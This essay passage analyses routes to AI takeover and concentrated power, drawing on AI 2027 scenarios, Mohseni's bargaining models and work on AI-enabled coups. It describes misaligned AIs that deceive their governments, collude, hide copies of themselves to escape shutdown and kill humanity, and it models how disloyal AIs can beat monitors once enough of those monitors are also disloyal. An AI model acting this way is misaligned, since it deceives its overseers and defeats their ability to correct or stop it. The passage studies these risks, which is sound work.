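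Churchill left office because the army, the police and the civil service would have obeyed the new government anyway. If AI systems did that work and took orders from the prime minister personally, a prime minister who lost an election could ignore the result much more easily. Expiry dates on emergency powers would therefore help only if someone outside the government controlled their renewal and the AI systems that enforced the law also obeyed it.

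### The owner of a chokepoint

A third side might not need an army if it controlled a resource that both humans and AI needed, such as advanced chips or electricity. Mohseni shows that this works only if nobody else can supply that resource.

Suppose an AI would lose 30% of its productivity without an input that two identical groups of humans can provide. If one group asks for 0.29 of the resources, the other can offer the same input for 0.25, and the first can then lower its demand to 0.20. However badly the AI needs the input, the groups keep undercutting each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A single supplier, or a coalition of suppliers that stays united, could hold out for as much as 0.30.

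The rest of humanity would then depend on how the supplier chose to treat them. Suppose all humans together need 0.20 of the resources to be as well off as before AI, while the supplier's owners, who are 1% of the population, need 0.002. If humans' only leverage is that the AI needs them, it would stop giving them enough for everyone once it could keep 80% of its productivity without them, but it would keep giving enough for the owners until it could keep 99.8%. In a similar example that Mohseni computed, the elite needs no goodwill from the AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else needs a lot of it much earlier. People could be better off on average than before AI even though most of them were worse off.

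A war would raise the price the owner could charge. Suppose again that war would destroy 20% of the resources. If exclusive access to new chips would give either side a 90% chance of winning, the side that bought them would expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the resources, and the other side would expect 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Each side would pay up to the difference, 0.64, for exclusive access, so the owner could end up with most of the resources without fighting. If a second company sold the same chips, both sides could arm and neither would have to pay nearly as much.

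After the war, the winner might refuse to give the third side what it was promised for its help. A third side that supplied chips or electricity the winner still needed could cut them off, so it could more easily enforce the deal than an ally that had already done its fighting.

The main weakness of a chokepoint's owner is that someone stronger could seize what it owns or tell it whom to supply. The Dutch company ASML has been the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, yet the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept it from selling them to China. The owner would need to defend the chokepoint or be able to disable it before anyone else could use it. High prices would also encourage both sides to build their own factories, so the owner might have only a few years to turn its leverage into lasting control.

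### AIs that settle with each other

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI that secretly has goals of its own. The two AIs want different things, but in 2028 they agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's armed forces that the other country is building terrifying new weapons. Both countries give their AIs more military control and let them run special zones of robot factories, which make a million new robots a month by the end of the year.

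In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the arms race. At the AIs' suggestion, they replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish but inherits the goals of the two AIs. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

The AIs settle because they would rather not fight each other, and they can bind themselves to the deal in a way that human governments can't. Two states can promise to share power, but neither can bind its future leaders. If two AIs could write their agreement into the goals of a common successor and then hand over power to it, neither would have to trust the other afterwards, though each would still need to check that the other hadn't hidden anything in the design. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligent systems could do this,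 but nobody knows whether they could.

The slowdown ending leaves a small human group in charge instead. In TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the American superintelligence follows the Oversight Committee. China's AI is also superintelligent but weaker and misaligned, and the United States negotiates a deal. OpenBrain eventually releases its AI to the public, and rapid growth follows. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) sum up the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The same starting point can lead to rule by a coalition of AIs or by a committee, depending on whether humans catch the first AI's deception in time.

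Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but say predicting how superhuman AI would go is an "impossible task". They have since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about what they think should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040, and use the extra time to solve alignment and distribute the technology's power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a similar proposal to spread the transition over about a decade, partly to reduce the danger of concentrated power.

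AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a race with more competitors. OpenBrain's misaligned Agent-4 expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. That copy and China's leading AI, Deep-1, merge into one organisation of several hundred thousand copies, and both systems work in every part of it so that neither can cheat. The American president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and the Chinese company later freezes its copies too, but by then Agent-4 has hidden others in cryptocurrency-mining farms and small data centres around the world.

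According to a reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the story ends with Consensus-1, an AI with a robot police force, ruling the Earth. It lets Agent-4 use up to 25% of the resources of space and China's AI up to 50%, and leaves the rest for humans. Another reader doubted that ownership would still mean much by then.

Humans could make such settlements harder by keeping AI systems from talking to one another. In the slowdown ending, researchers isolate several earlier versions of Agent-4 and ask them all about its secret research. They agree on the simplest lie, that humans couldn't understand the work, but contradict one another when asked for details. This method works only while humans control the computers. A country that isolated its own AI would also gain less if its rival's AI remained free to look for allies.

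### A third side, or the winner under another name

A human faction with an AI army is made up of humans, so its victory could count as a victory for the human side. A better test asks whom the faction rules and who could remove it. It is a third side if it rules both the rest of humanity and what remains of the AI side, and neither of them could remove it. The test gives these results:

| Who holds power after the contest | Could the rest of humanity remove it? | Could the AI side remove it? | Outcome |
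|---|---|---|---|
| An elected government that commands AI weapons | Yes | No | Human control |
| Someone like Reeves, who has also subdued an AI side | No | No | Third-party domination |
| A leader whose AI advisers could replace him at will | No | Yes | AI control |
| A separate AI that polices humans and other AIs | No | No | Third-party domination |

Reeves's own AI systems could physically overthrow him, as a king's bodyguards could overthrow the king. While they stay loyal, they belong to his faction and not to the AI side he rules. If they stop being loyal, he moves down to the third row, perhaps without noticing.

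In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs make a deal and take control, and humans then go extinct. This is not rule by a third side, because no AI side is left under someone else's rule. It looks like a third side's victory only if the two contestants are the United States and China.

National borders complicate the second row. Davidson and colleagues think the best way for one person to take over the world might be to stage a coup in the country that leads in AI and expand from there. Even without a coup, a democracy that used superintelligent AI to dominate the world would be answerable only to its own voters. Most of humanity could not remove its government, so for them it would be rule by a third side. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* worries more about this outcome than about a coup, and suggests that control by the United Nations might be the only acceptable kind.

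### What oppression would mean for humans and for AI

A third side might oppress people differently than past tyrannies did. A ruler whose AI systems did all the work would gain little from forcing people to work, so neglect might be more likely than exploitation. Mohseni cites research that found states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on their taxes. The ruler would still have a reason to restrict speech and movement, because people with nothing to lose might revolt.

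The AI side would be worth exploiting because it could do the work. People disagree about whether this would wrong the AI systems. If they have no experiences or interests, making them work is no worse than running any other machine. But some philosophers think that AI systems could become conscious, or that having lasting goals might be enough to give a system interests that matter. No accepted test can settle this. Martin lists suffering among conscious AI systems as a possible disaster but gives question marks instead of ratings for its severity and plausibility, since both depend partly on philosophical assumptions.

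Mohseni avoids the question of whether AI systems have feelings by defining an AI's preferences as whatever its behaviour reliably aims at. In that limited sense, a ruler could oppress AI systems that resisted shutdown and pursued their own goals, by making them serve the ruler's goals and deleting those that refused. This description is enough to predict that such systems would try to escape or rebel, but it does not establish that the ruler has wronged them.

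A ruler could also retrain the AI systems until they wanted to serve, leaving them with no frustrated goals and no reason to rebel. People would disagree about whether this had ended the oppression or made it complete. The same problem could arise with humans. In the race ending of AI 2027, the AIs keep bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves", which sit in something like offices all day and excitedly approve of whatever they see on their screens.

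### Whether such rule could last

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could give a ruler an "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable grip on power". Strikes would achieve little if AI systems could do the strikers' jobs, and protesters could not win over soldiers who were machines. The ruler could also replace loyal supporters with AI, removing those who are often best placed to overthrow a dictator. If the rule covered the whole world, no foreign power could help the opposition.

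Martin is more sceptical and gives a permanent, expanding totalitarian state low plausibility. Totalitarian states have been rare, and Martin thinks AI is more likely to lead to somewhat more authoritarian governments, which would be neither permanent nor as dangerous. Extremely persuasive AI could change this, though Martin finds that hard to analyse. Martin says these ratings are first impressions.

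An invented example shows how much depends on which dangers AI would remove. The risks are per year:

| Way the rule could end | Ordinary dictator | Dictator with AI soldiers and workers | The same, with safe succession and reliable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters turn on the ruler | 4% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Popular revolt | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The ruler dies and the succession fails | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
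| The ruler loses control of the AI | 0% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Chance of lasting 50 years | 3% | 10% | 67% |

AI soldiers and workers nearly eliminate the risks of betrayal and revolt, but the ruler can still die or lose control of the AI, so the regime has only a 10% chance of lasting 50 years. Even the regime in the last column has only a 2% chance of lasting 500 years. To last indefinitely, a regime would have to keep reducing its risks. If all the risks in the middle column halved every 20 years, that regime would have about a one in four chance of never falling.

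Succession is mainly a problem for human rulers. A committee could replace its members one at a time, but they might fight over the AI systems that keep them in power. An AI ruler would not grow old, but it might want to replace itself with a better version, and would then have to make sure the successor shared its goals.

Revolt would be more likely to succeed if the two ruled sides joined forces. If humans and the AI side each had a force of 60, a ruler with a force of 100 could defeat either one, but together they would have 120. The ruler would therefore try to keep them from allying, perhaps by treating one of them better. Their recent war would help the ruler, because each would remember the other as the enemy.

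The greatest danger to a human ruler may be the AI that put the ruler in power. Plotters who train AI systems to hide a loyalty from auditors are also teaching the systems how to hide disloyalty from the plotters. Both critics and defenders of Davidson and colleagues take this risk seriously, and one participant in the discussion thinks plotters would probably also carry out their AI advisers' plans without fully understanding them.

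Mohseni's work on competition among AI systems suggests how a ruler could lose control gradually. Suppose loyal systems give the ruler 30% of their resources, while disloyal ones secretly keep everything and so grow faster unless caught. Monitors catch 60% of the disloyal systems and take 80% of what each one has. Disloyal systems then lose an average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of their resources, more than the 30% that loyal systems give up, so the disloyal systems die out.

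If the monitors are AI systems too, some of them may be disloyal and ignore what they see. Once more than 37.5% of the systems are disloyal, the average penalty falls below 30% and the disloyal ones take over. A ruler who demanded 50% would lose control even if almost every system was loyal at first, because keeping that 50% would be worth more than avoiding the penalty. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the group of AI systems they watch, but a ruler who had replaced human staff with AI to avoid depending on people might have nobody outside that group to choose.

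The ruler might not know whether the AI was loyal. Suppose the ruler initially puts the chance at 50%. After a successful coup, a loyal AI would certainly hand over power, while a disloyal one would do so 40% of the time because a human figurehead was useful to it. If the AI hands over power, the chance that it is loyal rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%. If disloyal AIs would always hand over power too, the ruler learns nothing from the handover and the chance stays at 50%. A human third side could therefore appear to rule both humans and the AI side for years while its own AI held the real power.
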